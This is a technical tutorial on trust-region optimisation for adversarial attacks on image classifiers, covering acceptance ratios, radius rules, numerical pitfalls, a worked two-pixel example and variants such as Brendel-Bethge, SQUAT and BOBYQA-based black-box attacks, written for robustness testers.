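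The README of *TRAttack* doesn't specify how the released code handles a bad step, including whether it rejects one, and it gives no thresholds or radius limits. Both of its example commands include the switch "--adap", evidently for the adaptive radius, and cap the run at 2,000 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. A user can check for rejection by logging f for one image with the rival class fixed. If f ever rises from one current image to the next, the code does not reject steps.

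### Rejecting steps or always moving

Rejecting steps that fail the ratio test guarantees that f never rises. Each accepted step lowers f by at least a fixed fraction of the predicted decrease, here a tenth. An attack that accepts every step has no such guarantee, but it gets a new gradient from every forward pass and can cross a region of higher f that would stop an attack that rejects steps.

Two examples with a single pixel, which starts at 0, show that always moving and rejecting bad steps can each fail. In the first, f falls from 1 to 0.5 as the pixel rises to 0.1, climbs to 1.5 at 0.3, and then falls steadily to −2 at 1. The slope is always 5 or −5. With a radius of 0.35, the first step lands at 0.35, where f is 1.25 and ρ is about −0.14. An attack that always moves is then past the peak at 0.3. It halves its radius, takes two more steps, and succeeds at 0.875. An attack that rejects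 the step returns to 0, tries shorter steps, and settles near 0.1, where f is about 0.5.

In the second example, f falls from 1 to −0.5 as the pixel rises to 0.3, climbs to 2 at 0.55, and then declines slowly to 1.55 at 1. With a radius of 0.6, the first step lands on this final slope, where f is 1.95. The attack that can reject steps halves the radius and succeeds at 0.3. The other attack accepts the step, follows the slope to the end of the pixel range, and stays there.

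Rejected steps rarely add much running time. If an accepted step at most doubles the radius and a rejected step halves it, rejected steps can outnumber accepted ones by at most the number of halvings between the initial radius and the smallest one the attack reaches. An attack that starts at 0.1 and never goes below 0.001 has at most six more rejected steps than accepted ones. Each rejected step takes a third as long as an accepted one, so rejections add at most about a third to the running time, plus the time of two accepted steps. Rieussec and Bastin prove a general version of this bound for other growth and shrink factors.

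Auto-PGD compromises between accepting every step and rejecting poor ones. It moves at every iteration, but returns to the best image found so far when it halves its step size. A trust-region attack could do the same after several poor steps in a row. For a test with a fixed budget, where the attack may run for many iterations, rejecting poor steps and using a few random restarts is a sensible default, because each run makes steady progress and the restarts can find a way around barriers.

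### The ratio on a ReLU network

The margin of a ReLU network is linear within each piece of the image space, so ρ is 1, apart from rounding error, as long as a step stays in one piece. The region therefore grows until a step crosses into other pieces. Ten doublings increase its radius from 0.001 to about 1.

Once a step crosses pieces, ρ has a simple meaning. Let tₖ be the fraction of the step that lies in piece k, and gₖ the gradient there. Then

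ρ = Σₖ tₖ (gₖ·d) / (g·d)

On a piecewise-linear network, the acceptance ratio ρ is the average slope of f along the step divided by the slope at its start. If 70% of the step lies in the first linear piece and f then rises half as steeply as it had been falling, ρ is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. With a threshold of 0.9, the region grows only if the average slope is more than 90% of the initial slope. The radius therefore adapts to how quickly the gradient changes from piece to piece.

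A step can have a ρ of 1 and still be longer than necessary. If the margin is 1 and its slope is 10, the boundary is 0.1 away. If Δ has grown to 0.8 and the whole step lies in one linear piece of the classifier, the prediction is exact, but the perturbation is eight times as long as necessary. The published loop stops at the first wrong label, so it keeps that perturbation.

This may partly explain a gap in Yao and colleagues' results. Their adaptive attack was usually about as good as a version with a hand-tuned fixed radius, but on an ImageNet VGG-16, its worst ℓ2 perturbation was 3.8% of the image's norm, compared with 1.2% for the fixed radius. They attribute the adaptive version's slightly weaker CIFAR-10 results to "relaxed" thresholds, which they left at their defaults. Raising the thresholds would slow the region's growth but would not prevent overshooting within a single piece, where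 ρ exceeds any threshold below 1.

### What convergence proofs guarantee

Besides the conditions listed above with the Cauchy point, Rieussec and Bastin's convergence proof requires that the gradient change no faster than a fixed rate L and that the method reject steps whose ρ is below a positive threshold.

They then show that the details of the radius rule hardly matter, provided that it meets three conditions:

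- The radius never falls below a fixed multiple of the smallest gradient norm so far, for a given bound on curvature.
- After a poor prediction, it shrinks by at least a fixed factor.
- After a good prediction, it grows by at most a fixed factor.

Under these conditions the gradient tends to zero. The number of steps needed to bring its norm below a tolerance τ grows at most in proportion to 1/τ², and no method that uses only function values and gradients has a better worst-case rate. If the acceptance threshold is zero instead of positive, the gradient is sure to become small from time to time but may not stay small. Rieussec and Bastin cite a one-dimensional example by Yuan in which a method with a zero threshold cycles among three points, two of which are not stationary.

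The key step in the proof is that a short enough step always succeeds. For a first-order ℓ2 step, the predicted fall is Δ‖g‖ and the linear model's error is at most ½LΔ², so

|ρ − 1| ≤ LΔ / (2‖g‖)

If ‖g‖ is 4 and L is 10, every step shorter than 0.72 has a ρ above 0.1. The radius therefore can't shrink toward zero while the gradient is still large.

ReLU networks violate the condition on L because their gradient jumps at every kink. However large ‖g‖ is, the image may lie so close to a kink that only a minute step is safe. For example, take two pixels and the margin

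f = 10|x₁ − 0.5| − x₂ + 0.5

which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. The attack starts at x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.2, where f is 0.4. It could succeed by moving x₁ to 0.5 and raising x₂ above 0.5. The gradient, however, points almost entirely along x₁, so each step mainly sends the first pixel across the kink. With an acceptance threshold of 0.1, an accepted ℓ2 step must bring x₁ closer to 0.5 by at least 9% of the step's length. Only 0.01 of that distance is available, so all the accepted steps together cover at most about 0.11, and x₂ rises by about a tenth of that. Unless the attack happens to land exactly on the kink, f never falls below 0.28. The gradient's norm is about 10 throughout, so nothing in the proof's conclusion holds.

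Yao and colleagues' rule does better here, although it falls outside the theory because it never rejects a step and its lower limit on Δ can stop the radius from shrinking after a poor prediction, as the theory requires. With a lower limit of 0.01, the first pixel jumps back and forth across the kink while the second rises by at least 0.001 per step, and the attack succeeds after a few hundred steps. Averaging the gradient over nearby images, as in the SmoothHess tests above, is a better remedy. Close to the kink, the slopes along x₁ on either side largely cancel, so the average points along x₂.

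A network with smooth activations satisfies the condition on L, since its second derivatives are bounded over the valid pixel range. The guarantee is still weaker than an attacker needs, because a small gradient does not ensure that f is below zero. The proofs also assume unbounded variables, so with pixel limits the relevant quantity is the slope along permitted directions, not the full gradient.

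### Newer ratios and radius rules

Two of the rules in recent work would be easy to add to an attack. One is the retrospective ratio, which Rieussec and Bastin analyse along with four other classes of radius rule. The method decides whether to accept the step with the ordinary ρ, but waits to resize the region until it has built the model at the new point. It then checks how well the new model accounts for the step just taken. For a linear model, with g₊ as the gradient at the new image, the ratio is

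ρ_retro = [f(x + d) − f(x)] / (g₊·d)

The retrospective ratio takes only one more dot product, because the attack needs g₊ for its next step anyway. It can detect a kink that the ordinary ratio misses. Suppose f falls with a slope of −4 over the first 0.39 of a step of length 0.4, then rises with a slope of 4 over the last 0.01. The ordinary ρ is 0.95, so the attack would enlarge the region just when it needs to reverse direction. The retrospective ratio is −0.95, so the attack would shrink the region.

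Gradient-scaled rules set the radius Δ to a multiple of the gradient norm ‖g‖ and adjust the multiple. They suit attacks less well because doubling every logit doubles the initial radius without changing any label. With cross-entropy, a confident prediction would also make the first region extremely small.

The other rule changes the ratio itself. Sirotenko (2026), in *On the Universality of Simple Trust-Region Algorithms*, studies an existing modification that demands a larger fall from longer steps. In the notation used here, it is

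ρ′ = [f(x + d) − f(x)] / (m(d) − ½ϑ min(‖g‖, ‖g₊‖) ‖d‖)

where ϑ is a positive constant. If the Hessian changes at a bounded rate and the solver finds the exact step, the worst-case number of steps grows as 1/τ^1.5 instead of 1/τ². For a tolerance of 0.01, that is a factor of ten, ignoring constants. The method does not need to know how smooth the function is.

Computing the modified ratio requires the gradient at the trial image, so a rejected step may require a backward pass as well. An attack can avoid most of this work by computing the ordinary ρ first. For any step that lowers f, the modified ratio is never larger than the ordinary one, so a step that fails the ordinary test also fails the modified test. The attack therefore computes the new gradient only for steps that pass the ordinary test, and it will use most of those gradients anyway.

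The thresholds have to change too. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, g₊ equals g, and the modified ratio of a full-length ℓ2 step is 1/(1 + ϑ/2). With ϑ = 1 the ratio is 0.67, so an attack that kept Yao and colleagues' threshold of 0.9 would never enlarge its region, however accurate the model. For the general result, Sirotenko requires the upper threshold to be below 1/(1 + ϑ), which is 0.5 when ϑ = 1. The faster rate depends on a smooth Hessian, so the modification is of interest mainly for second-order attacks on networks with smooth activations. Both papers concern smooth optimisation in general, and neither shows that these rules find adversarial images faster.

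### Noisy function values

Some classifiers give different outputs for the same image, for example because they use dropout at test time or resize the input at random as a defence. The numerator of ρ is then the difference between two noisy numbers. If each has a standard deviation of 0.05, their difference has one of about 0.07. The resulting error in ρ is about 0.07 when the predicted fall is 1, which is harmless, but about 0.7 when the predicted fall is 0.1, so the attack will often shrink the region after a good step. A smaller region means a smaller predicted fall and an even noisier ratio, so the radius can collapse even when the quadratic model is accurate.

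Scheinberg and Xie (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Optimization with Unreliable Inputs*, analyse a harder case, in which more than half of the gradient estimates may be arbitrarily wrong and the function values are noisy. They prove high-probability bounds on the number of iterations a trust-region or line-search method needs. Their approach relies on function values often being more reliable than gradients. In one of their examples, 5% of a dataset consists of outliers and each estimate uses 32 data points. Only 19% of the gradient estimates are free of outliers, but the estimate of a bounded loss is badly wrong only when a sample contains several outliers, and the chance of five or more is about 2%.

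Rejecting steps helps when attacking a randomised classifier, because an attack that compares function values can discard most of the steps produced by bad gradients, whereas one that always moves takes them all. The comparison is more reliable if both evaluations use the same random draw, because much of the noise then cancels. Scheinberg and Xie allow for this with an alternative assumption, which limits the error in the difference between two function values instead of the error in each. In practice, the attack uses the same random seed for both forward passes and averages ρ over several seeds so that it does not adapt to a single draw.

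### When the ratio fails

If rounding makes the cross-entropy gradient zero, the denominator of ρ, m(d), is zero too. In the ℓ∞ norm, the step is also zero, so ρ is 0/0, which software records as "not a number" (NaN). Every comparison with NaN is false, so Yao and colleagues' rule would then never change the radius or the image. In the ℓ2 norm, dividing by ‖g‖ fills the image with NaN values. All the logits are then NaN, and many libraries report the first class as having the largest logit, which the attack may count as a success. The code should check for a zero gradient and accept a step only if "ρ ≥ threshold" is true, because a test written as "reject if ρ < threshold" would accept the step when ρ is NaN.

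Rounding error can distort ρ when the predicted fall is small. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers are about 0.000002 apart in single precision and about 0.016 apart in 16-bit half precision. Suppose the logits are around 20, the slope is 4 and Δ is 0.001, so the predicted fall is 0.004. In half precision, the computed fall is likely to be either 0 or 0.016, which makes ρ either 0 or about 4. A ratio that jumps among a few values, including exactly zero, is a typical sign of rounding error. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so even in single precision the noise can be much larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

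The best remedy is to compute f in higher precision. A common safeguard is to subtract a small allowance r, roughly the size of the rounding error, from both changes:

ρ = [f(x + d) − f(x) − r] / [m(d) − r]

When both changes are much smaller than r, this ratio is close to 1, and noise no longer causes the radius to shrink. The attack then accepts almost any tiny step, so it also needs a rule for stopping when f has not fallen for some time.

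When a step fails at the minimum radius Δ_min, an attack that rejects failed steps leaves both the image and the radius unchanged, so every later iteration repeats the failure until the iteration limit. An attack that always moves changes the image very slowly. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00001, for example, 5,000 iterations can change a pixel by at most 0.05. In the log, Δ stays at its minimum for many iterations while f hardly changes. The cause may be a nearby kink, rounding, or a prediction made for the unclipped step. The tester should restart the attack from a random nearby image, choose another rival class, or average the gradient. If the attack still fails, the tester should report the image as a stalled run, because the failure is weak evidence of robustness.

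Code that attacks many images at once may compute a single ρ from their total or average margin and use it to set one radius for the whole batch. Suppose f falls by 9.5 on one image, against a predicted fall of 10, and rises by 0.1 on another, against a predicted fall of 0.1. The combined ratio is 9.4/10.1, or 0.93, so the code enlarges the region for both images even though ρ is −1 for the second. Each image needs its own f, ρ, Δ and decision to move. A tester can check for this fault by attacking one image alone and then as part of a batch, since the results should match apart from rounding error. The check is worth running on *TRAttack*, which can load many images at once and whose README doesn't mention separate radii.

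A ReLU network also offers a simple test of the whole calculation. With the margin as f, a linear model and a small enough radius, ρ has to be 1. The tester runs the attack in double precision and lowers Δ until ρ settles. If it settles anywhere else, the value often points to the fault:

| ρ at a small radius | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| −1 | Reversed sign in f or g |
| 0 | The image did not change, often because of rounding to 8-bit values |
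| Between 0 and 1 | The denominator uses the unclipped step |
| About 4.4 on ImageNet | The gradient is for normalised inputs but the step is on the original scale |
| Different on every run | Dropout or other randomness is active |

If ρ approaches 1 as Δ shrinks but then moves away again, rounding error is dominating the ratio. The radius at which this begins is a sensible lower limit for Δ.

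## A complete attack worked by hand on two pixels

This example runs the whole loop on an image with only two pixels, so a reader can check every number with a pocket calculator. The pixels start at 0.4 and 0.98 and must stay between 0 and 1. With s and t as their changes from the start, the margin is

f = 0.08 − 0.8s − 0.6t + 2s²

The margin f starts at 0.08, and the attack succeeds when f falls below zero. The gradient at the start is (−0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. The margin has a curvature of 4 along the first pixel and none along the second, so it resembles the margin of a network with smooth activations. Every run uses the ℓ2 norm and an initial radius Δ of 0.6, and only the last comparison sets an overall budget. Unless stated otherwise, the attack accepts a step if ρ is above 0.1 and halves Δ if ρ is below 0.25.

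Brightening either pixel lowers f at first, but the second pixel can rise by only 0.02. The attack needs that small rise, because if t stays at 0, f can fall only to exactly zero, at s = 0.2. If t is 0.02, f is negative for s between about 0.123 and 0.277, with a minimum of −0.012 at s = 0.2. The smallest perturbation that succeeds has length about 0.124.

### First-order run

The first-order model is m(d) = −0.8d₁ − 0.6d₂. Its best step goes straight against the gradient for the full radius:

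d = 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.36)

This would raise the second pixel to 1.34, so clipping reduces the step to (0.48, 0.02). The margin there is

f = 0.08 − 0.384 − 0.012 + 0.4608 = 0.1448

The model predicts a change of −0.384 − 0.012 = −0.396 for the clipped step, but f rises by 0.0648. The ratio ρ is 0.0648/(−0.396), or about −0.16. The attack rejects the step, returns to the original image and halves Δ to 0.3.

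The gradient at the original image has not changed, so the next step is half as long, (0.24, 0.18), and clipping gives (0.24, 0.02). Now

f = 0.08 − 0.192 − 0.012 + 0.1152 = −0.0088

The predicted change is −0.204 and the actual change is −0.0888, so ρ is about 0.44. The attack accepts the step and succeeds. The slope along the first pixel reverses at s = 0.2, which the linear model cannot represent, and the only sign of the reversal during the attack is the failed first trial. Halving the radius corrected the overshoot without any curvature computation.

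### Second-order run

The second-order model adds 2d₁², which makes it exact, because f is itself quadratic. A real network would not be so convenient.

The solver looks for the multiplier λ that gives the step a length of 0.6. Since H is diagonal, the optimality conditions reduce to

d₁ = 0.8/(4 + λ) and d₂ = 0.6/λ

At λ = 1 the step is (0.16, 0.6), which is slightly too long at 0.621. One Newton update, as described earlier, raises λ to 1.037, and the step becomes (0.159, 0.579). Clipping reduces the step to (0.159, 0.02), which brings f to about −0.0086, so the attack succeeds on its first trial.

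The solver doesn't account for the pixel limits, so it uses most of the radius on the second pixel, and the first stops at 0.159 instead of 0.2.

This step also shows how much the ratio depends on where the attack evaluates m:

| Step used for the prediction | Predicted change | Actual change | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped, (0.159, 0.020) | −0.0886 | −0.0886 | 1 |
| Unclipped, (0.159, 0.579) | −0.4238 | −0.0886 | 0.21 |

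Using the unclipped prediction makes ρ low even though the model is exact, so the attack would halve the radius. The error is harmless in this run because the attack is already over. If the slope along the second pixel were −2 instead of −0.6, the same calculation would give a ρ of about 0.08. Unless the attack checked the label first, it would then reject a successful step whose effect the model had predicted exactly.

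General-purpose optimisers can have the same fault. Retro is an optimiser that reflects steps off the limits instead of clipping them. Its documentation, *Internals*, warns that the predicted change is computed from the step before reflection, while the actual change is computed from the point after it. The ratio may therefore mislead near a limit. An earlier passage says the prediction is computed after reflection, so a user would have to check the code. SciPy's *trf.py*, a trust-region routine for least-squares problems, evaluates its model only after fitting the step within the limits.

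Approximate solvers do less well on this example. The Cauchy point, which takes one Hessian product, is (0.3125, 0.234). Truncated conjugate gradients uses a second product and continues to (0.3125, 0.512), moving only the second pixel further. Clipping reduces both steps to (0.3125, 0.02), so the second product makes no difference. At that point f is still 0.0133, and the attack needs another step. The second pixel is now at its limit with a negative gradient, so an attack that freezes blocked pixels searches only along the first one and lands exactly at s = 0.2. Freezing would not have helped at the start, because the second pixel was at 0.98 and not yet blocked.

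### Pixel limits inside the subproblem

If the solver knows about the pixel limits, it holds t at 0.02 and minimises −0.8s + 2s² over s. The slope, −0.8 + 4s, is zero at s = 0.2. The step (0.2, 0.02) has a length of only 0.201, well inside the trust region, and gives

f = 0.08 − 0.16 − 0.012 + 0.08 = −0.012

This is the lowest margin that any valid image can reach in this example.

SciPy gets close to this point without solving a constrained subproblem. For each variable, it adds an extra curvature of |gᵢ| divided by the distance to the limit ahead. Here that is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, for the first pixel and 0.6/0.02, or 30, for the second. The minimum of the altered model is at

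s = 0.8/(4 + 1.33) = 0.15 and t = 0.6/30 = 0.02

The margin there is −0.007, so this step also succeeds at once. The scaling discourages large moves toward a nearby limit before the solver makes them, whereas clipping cancels them afterwards. SciPy also measures the radius in scaled variables, but a radius of 0.6 doesn't restrict this step.

Including the limits does not help the first-order attack here. With t held at 0.02, the linear model's best permitted step is (0.5997, 0.02), which puts all the remaining length into the first pixel. This overshoots further than the clipped step did, and f rises to 0.307. After halving Δ, the attack accepts (0.299, 0.02), where f is 0.0077, just short of success. The next step overshoots in the other direction and is rejected, and the fourth trial succeeds at (0.149, 0.02). The linear model overestimates the decrease in f, and clipping happened to shorten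 its steps, while the exact solution used the full radius.

### Moving even when f rises

In the next run, the first-order attack keeps every new image, as in Yao and colleagues' printed algorithm, but still halves Δ after a poor ratio. It moves to (0.48, 0.02) even though f rises to 0.1448. The gradient there is (1.12, −0.6). Its first component has changed sign, so the next step goes back toward the minimum. With Δ = 0.3, that step is (−0.264, 0.142). The second pixel is already at 1, so clipping removes the step's second component and the total perturbation becomes (0.216, 0.02). There f is about −0.0115, and ρ for the step is 0.53.

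This run ends with a lower margin than the run that rejected the bad step, because the gradient at the worse image contained new information. Rejecting bad steps is therefore not always necessary, but resizing the trust region is necessary here. If Δ stays at 0.6, the first pixel eventually alternates between s = 0.46 and s = −0.06, on opposite sides of the minimum. The margin is about 0.12 at both points, so the attack never succeeds.

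A method can even have a convergence guarantee without computing f or rejecting steps. Gratton, Jerad and Toint (2024), in *Complexity of Adagrad and other first-order methods for nonconvex optimization problems*, analyse a trust-region method with a separate radius for each variable. Their measure of remaining progress, χᵢ, is the size of the slope times the distance the variable can still move downhill, up to a maximum of 1. In the version based on Adagrad, a common method for training networks, the radius is

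Δᵢ = χᵢ / √(ς + the sum of all χᵢ² so far)

where ς is a small positive constant. The radius tends to shrink as the sum grows, whether or not the last step helped. The limits are part of the subproblem, and the optional curvature term takes at most one Hessian product for the basic step.

On the two-pixel image, with no curvature term and ς = 0.01, the method gives:

| Step | s | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|
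| 1 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.308 |
| 2 | −0.356 | 0.020 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.430 | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.020 | −0.0086 |

The margin rises to more than seven times its starting value before the attack succeeds. Gratton and colleagues prove that, on a smooth function bounded below, their method matches the standard worst-case rate of a projected-gradient method that uses function values, even though theirs does not. The guarantee implies success here only because the example has a single point where no permitted direction decreases f, and f is negative there.

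Working without function values is an advantage when f is noisy. Bellavia, Gratton and colleagues extend the approach to noisy gradients in *Fast Stochastic AdaGrad for Nonconvex Bound-Constrained Optimization using Second-Order Information* (2025) and prove a similar rate with high probability. Their proof needs a condition on the gradient errors, and they show that gradients that are only correct on average may not be enough.

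### Comparing the runs

The table lists every trial in the four main runs. The last three columns are running totals, and the forward-pass count includes one pass for the original image.

| Run | Δ | Perturbation | f | ρ | Length | Forward passes | Gradients | Hessian products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, can reject | 0.6 | (0.480, 0.020) | 0.1448 | −0.16 | 0.480 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
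| | 0.3 | (0.240, 0.020) | −0.0088 | 0.44 | 0.241 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| First-order, always moves | 0.6 | (0.480, 0.020) | 0.1448 | −0.16 | 0.480 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | 0.3 | (0.216, 0.020) | −0.0115 | 0.53 | 0.216 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second-order, clipped | 0.6 | (0.159, 0.020) | −0.0086 | 1 | 0.160 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second-order, limits in subproblem | 0.6 | (0.200, 0.020) | −0.0120 | 1 | 0.201 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With only two pixels, two Hessian products give all of H, so evaluating the model at the clipped step requires no further products.

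If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the run that can reject steps takes as long as 5 forward passes, and the run that always moves takes as long as 7. A Hessian product takes at least as long as a gradient, so each second-order run takes as long as at least 8. The second-order attacks are the slowest, even though their model is perfect and they need only one trial.

The run that needs the least computation produces the longest perturbation, almost twice the minimum length of 0.124. Suppose the test has a perturbation budget of 0.2. If the tester ignores the budget during the attack and discards longer perturbations afterwards, only the clipped second-order run counts as a success. If the first-order attack instead projects each trial exactly onto the permitted set, its first trial becomes (0.199, 0.020), where f is −0.0120, and the attack succeeds immediately. The budget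 is unusually helpful here because it stops the step almost exactly where f is lowest along it.

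## Variants for missing gradients, smallest perturbations and adversarial training

The two-pixel attack had access to the gradient, could evaluate f after every trial, and stopped as soon as the label changed. Some testers want the smallest perturbation instead of the first one that works. Others can query a classifier but cannot compute its derivatives, and adversarial training needs an attack fast enough to run on every batch. The variants below keep some kind of local model, but most drop the acceptance ratio.

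| Need | Attack | Local model | Limit on the step | Check after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | Brendel-Bethge | Flat class boundary | Trust region, radius set by the user | No ratio test |
| Smallest perturbation | SQUAT | Flat boundaries, then curved ones | Fixed damping factor | No ratio test |
| Scores but no gradients | BOBYQA attack | Linear or quadratic fit to queried values | Trust region | Ratio test inside the optimiser |
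| Labels only | CDBA | Circle fitted to the boundary | Fixed search path | Label of each queried image |
| Fast adversarial training | SORA | Quadratic along the sign direction | Fixed maximum length | None |

### Walking along the decision boundary

Yao and colleagues' loop approaches the boundary from the original image and does not correct any overshoot. The Brendel-Bethge attack (Brendel et al., 2019) starts on the other side of the boundary, at an image that the classifier already mislabels. This image is often far from the original, and the attack follows the boundary towards the original.

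In their experiments, the starting point was the nearest other image, in the ℓ2 norm, that the classifier put in a different class. A binary search of up to ten steps along the straight line between the two images then finds a point close to the boundary. From there, each iteration solves this subproblem:

minimise ‖x₀ − x − d‖ subject to

- g·d = −f(x), which puts the new image on the linear estimate of the boundary
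- ‖d‖₂ ≤ Δ, the trust region
- 0 ≤ xᵢ + dᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel

In this variant, the attack minimizes the distance to the original image and uses the linear model of f as a constraint. The function f is the margin over the strongest rival class, which the attack chooses again at every step. The distance can be the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, the sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) or the number of changed values (ℓ0), but the trust region is always Euclidean.

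Two details in the paper matter when reimplementing its attack. The paper prints the constraint as g·d = f(x), but it should be g·d = −f(x). If g is the gradient of f, as the paper defines it, a step that satisfies the printed equation doubles f to first order instead of cancelling it. The paper also limits the squared length of the step to r, so the radius Δ is √r.

Brendel and colleagues solve the subproblem through its dual, which replaces the constraints with multipliers. In the ℓ2 norm, the best step has entries

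dᵢ = (x₀ᵢ − xᵢ − μgᵢ)/(1 + λ), clipped to the range from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ

The multiplier μ keeps the step on the linear boundary, and λ shortens it to fit the trust region. The solver finds these two numbers without running the network. If the estimated boundary is further than Δ, no step satisfies every condition, and the code needs a fallback, such as moving as far as possible towards the boundary.

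The two-pixel image from the previous section illustrates the method. Its margin is f = 0.08 − 0.8s − 0.6t + 2s², and t cannot exceed 0.02. Suppose the attack starts from the successful perturbation (s, t) = (0.2, 0.02).

1. A binary search towards the original image finds the boundary at about (0.136, 0.014), where the perturbation has length 0.137.
2. The gradient there is about (−0.256, −0.6), so the attack can lower s and stay on the estimated boundary by raising t. It does so until t reaches its limit, which gives the step (−0.015, 0.006).
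3. The new perturbation is (0.121, 0.020). Because the real boundary curves, f is 0.00045 there, and the classifier is just correct again.
4. The next subproblem requires g·d = −0.00045, which moves s back up to about 0.1225. The perturbation now has length 0.124, the smallest possible value to three decimals.

All four runs in the previous section ended with longer perturbations, between 0.160 and 0.241. But f is still about 0.000004 above zero after step 4, because the linear model slightly underestimates f at each step. An attack should therefore aim a little past the boundary and keep the shortest perturbation that has changed the label.

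The example also suggests why the attack can work without a ratio test. If a step leaves the boundary, f(x) is no longer zero, and the next constraint corrects the error. The radius is the only parameter the user has to tune, and its exact value matters little. In Brendel and colleagues' tests, changing the best radius setting by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened the results by less than 15%, whereas changing CW's learning rate by a factor of ten worsened its results by almost 50%. The self-correcting constraint probably explains part of this insensitivity. In addition, a large radius no longer affects the steps once they have become short.

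The tests covered six networks, with 1,000 images for each. Every attack ran five times per image, with up to 96 combinations of settings. These are median ℓ2 perturbations for four of the networks, so lower is better:

| Network | CW | DDN | Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
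| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The gains are large on the defended MNIST networks and tiny on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are more reliable near the boundary, and that an attack starting from the original image may begin where a defence has made gradients useless. This explanation fits the table, but they didn't test it separately, for example by also starting DDN near the boundary.

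The attack usually came close to its final ℓ2 result within 10 to 20 queries, while CW often needed several hundred. A single run, with one setting instead of eight and one repetition instead of five, performed 15% to 19% worse than the results in the table. PGD and CW dropped by about as much. Getting results comparable to the table's therefore requires several starting points.

### SQUAT and its fixed damping

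Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, also minimise the distance to the original image. Sequential quadratic programming replaces a hard constrained problem with a series of quadratic problems, each with linear constraints. Their attack, SQUAT, aims at a chosen class k and solves

minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to zᵢ(x) ≤ zₖ(x) for every class i

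To find the smallest perturbation to any wrong class, the user runs it once for each class and keeps the best result.

SQUAT starts from a random image of class k. At each iteration it replaces every class boundary with a flat one, computed from the gradients at the current image. The flat boundaries enclose a region that the linear model assigns to class k, and the solver finds the point in that region closest to x₀. SQUAT then moves a fixed fraction α of the way to that point.

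After 2,000 such iterations, it switches to a second-order model. In the quadratic objective, the matrix changes from the identity I to

I + Σᵢ λᵢ(∇²zᵢ − ∇²zₖ)

where λᵢ is the multiplier for class i from the previous subproblem. A large λᵢ means that the boundary with class i is holding the image away from the original, so the curvature of that boundary counts most. SQUAT moves a fraction β of each second-order step and continues for as long as the subproblem's constraints can hold together, typically for about 20 iterations.

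The two fractions limit the step, as a trust region does, but they shorten every step by the same proportion, however accurate the last prediction was. The user has to find α by trial. Beuzeville and colleagues compared values in short first-order runs on three versions of a small MNIST network. The median was best at α = 0.9 for the ordinary network and for one trained on DDN images, but at 0.4 for one trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. On the TRADES network, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the median from 1.68 to 2.01. They eventually chose 0.3 for that network because it better balanced small and large perturbations, and they fixed β at 0.15 everywhere. A ratio test could have adjusted the fraction during each run.

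They then attacked the first 500 MNIST test images and compared SQUAT with several attacks, including ALMA, which adjusts the weight on its misclassification penalty as it runs. The median ℓ2 perturbations were:

| Attack | Ordinary | DDN-trained | TRADES-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 |
| DDN | 1.31 | 2.55 | 1.80 |

SQUAT did slightly better than ALMA on the ordinary network and worse on both robust ones. It also needed far more computation. On the TRADES network, Beuzeville and colleagues estimate 36,000 backward passes per image for SQUAT and 4,000 for ALMA. Almost half of SQUAT's total comes from the 20 or so second-order iterations, because the solver needs the full Hessian. They suggest reducing this with solvers that use only Hessian-vector products.

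It is also unclear how much the curvature contributed. The network, SmallCNN, normally has ReLU activations. If the constraints used its logits, every ∇²z was zero, the matrix was still the identity, and the "second-order" iterations were first-order ones with heavier damping. The damping alone could improve the result, since smaller steps help the image converge. A run that kept the first-order model and lowered α to 0.15 at the end would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

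The printed subproblem also has no pixel limits. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so an attack that can push them below zero has freedom that a valid attack lacks. If the code did not add the limits, SQUAT's medians are too low for a fair comparison, which matters because its lead is only 0.02.

### Fitting a model to queried scores

A tester who can see a classifier's output probabilities but not its weights cannot compute g with a backward pass. The tester can instead query the classifier at several nearby images and fit the local model to the outputs. In *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) do this with BOBYQA (bound optimisation by quadratic approximation), an optimiser that Michael Powell published in 2009.

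Their attack aims at a chosen class k within an ℓ∞ budget. It minimises

f = log Σⱼ pⱼ − log pₖ

where the sum runs over every class except k. The softmax's denominator cancels, so f is close to the largest rival logit minus the target's. It therefore behaves like a margin and does not flatten as cross-entropy does when the classifier is confident.

To fit a quadratic, BOBYQA looks for a constant, a slope vector and a symmetric curvature matrix that reproduce f at every queried image. With n pixels, the quadratic has

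1 + n + n(n + 1)/2

coefficients, and each query supplies one equation. For a CIFAR-10 image, that makes about 4.7 million coefficients. With fewer queries, infinitely many quadratics fit the data equally well. Take a single pixel u, with f = 1 at u = 0 and f = 0 at u = 1. The line 1 − u fits both values, but so does 1 − u + cu(1 − u) for any c. At u = 0.5 these models predict 0.5 + 0.25c, which could be anything.

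Among the quadratics that fit the samples, BOBYQA chooses the one whose curvature matrix differs least from the previous matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The starting matrix is zero, so BOBYQA would choose the straight line in the one-pixel example. It then minimises the model inside the trust region, queries the classifier at the result, replaces one of the old samples with that image and fits the model again.

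Powell's optimiser still resizes its region by comparing the predicted change with the actual one, and it centres each model on the best image so far, so a bad step loses no progress. But the ratio test can adjust the radius only a few times, because Ughi and colleagues allow about five queries after the first model before they move on to other pixels. They set the initial radius to a third of the permitted range and report that the search usually reaches a corner of that range within five steps.

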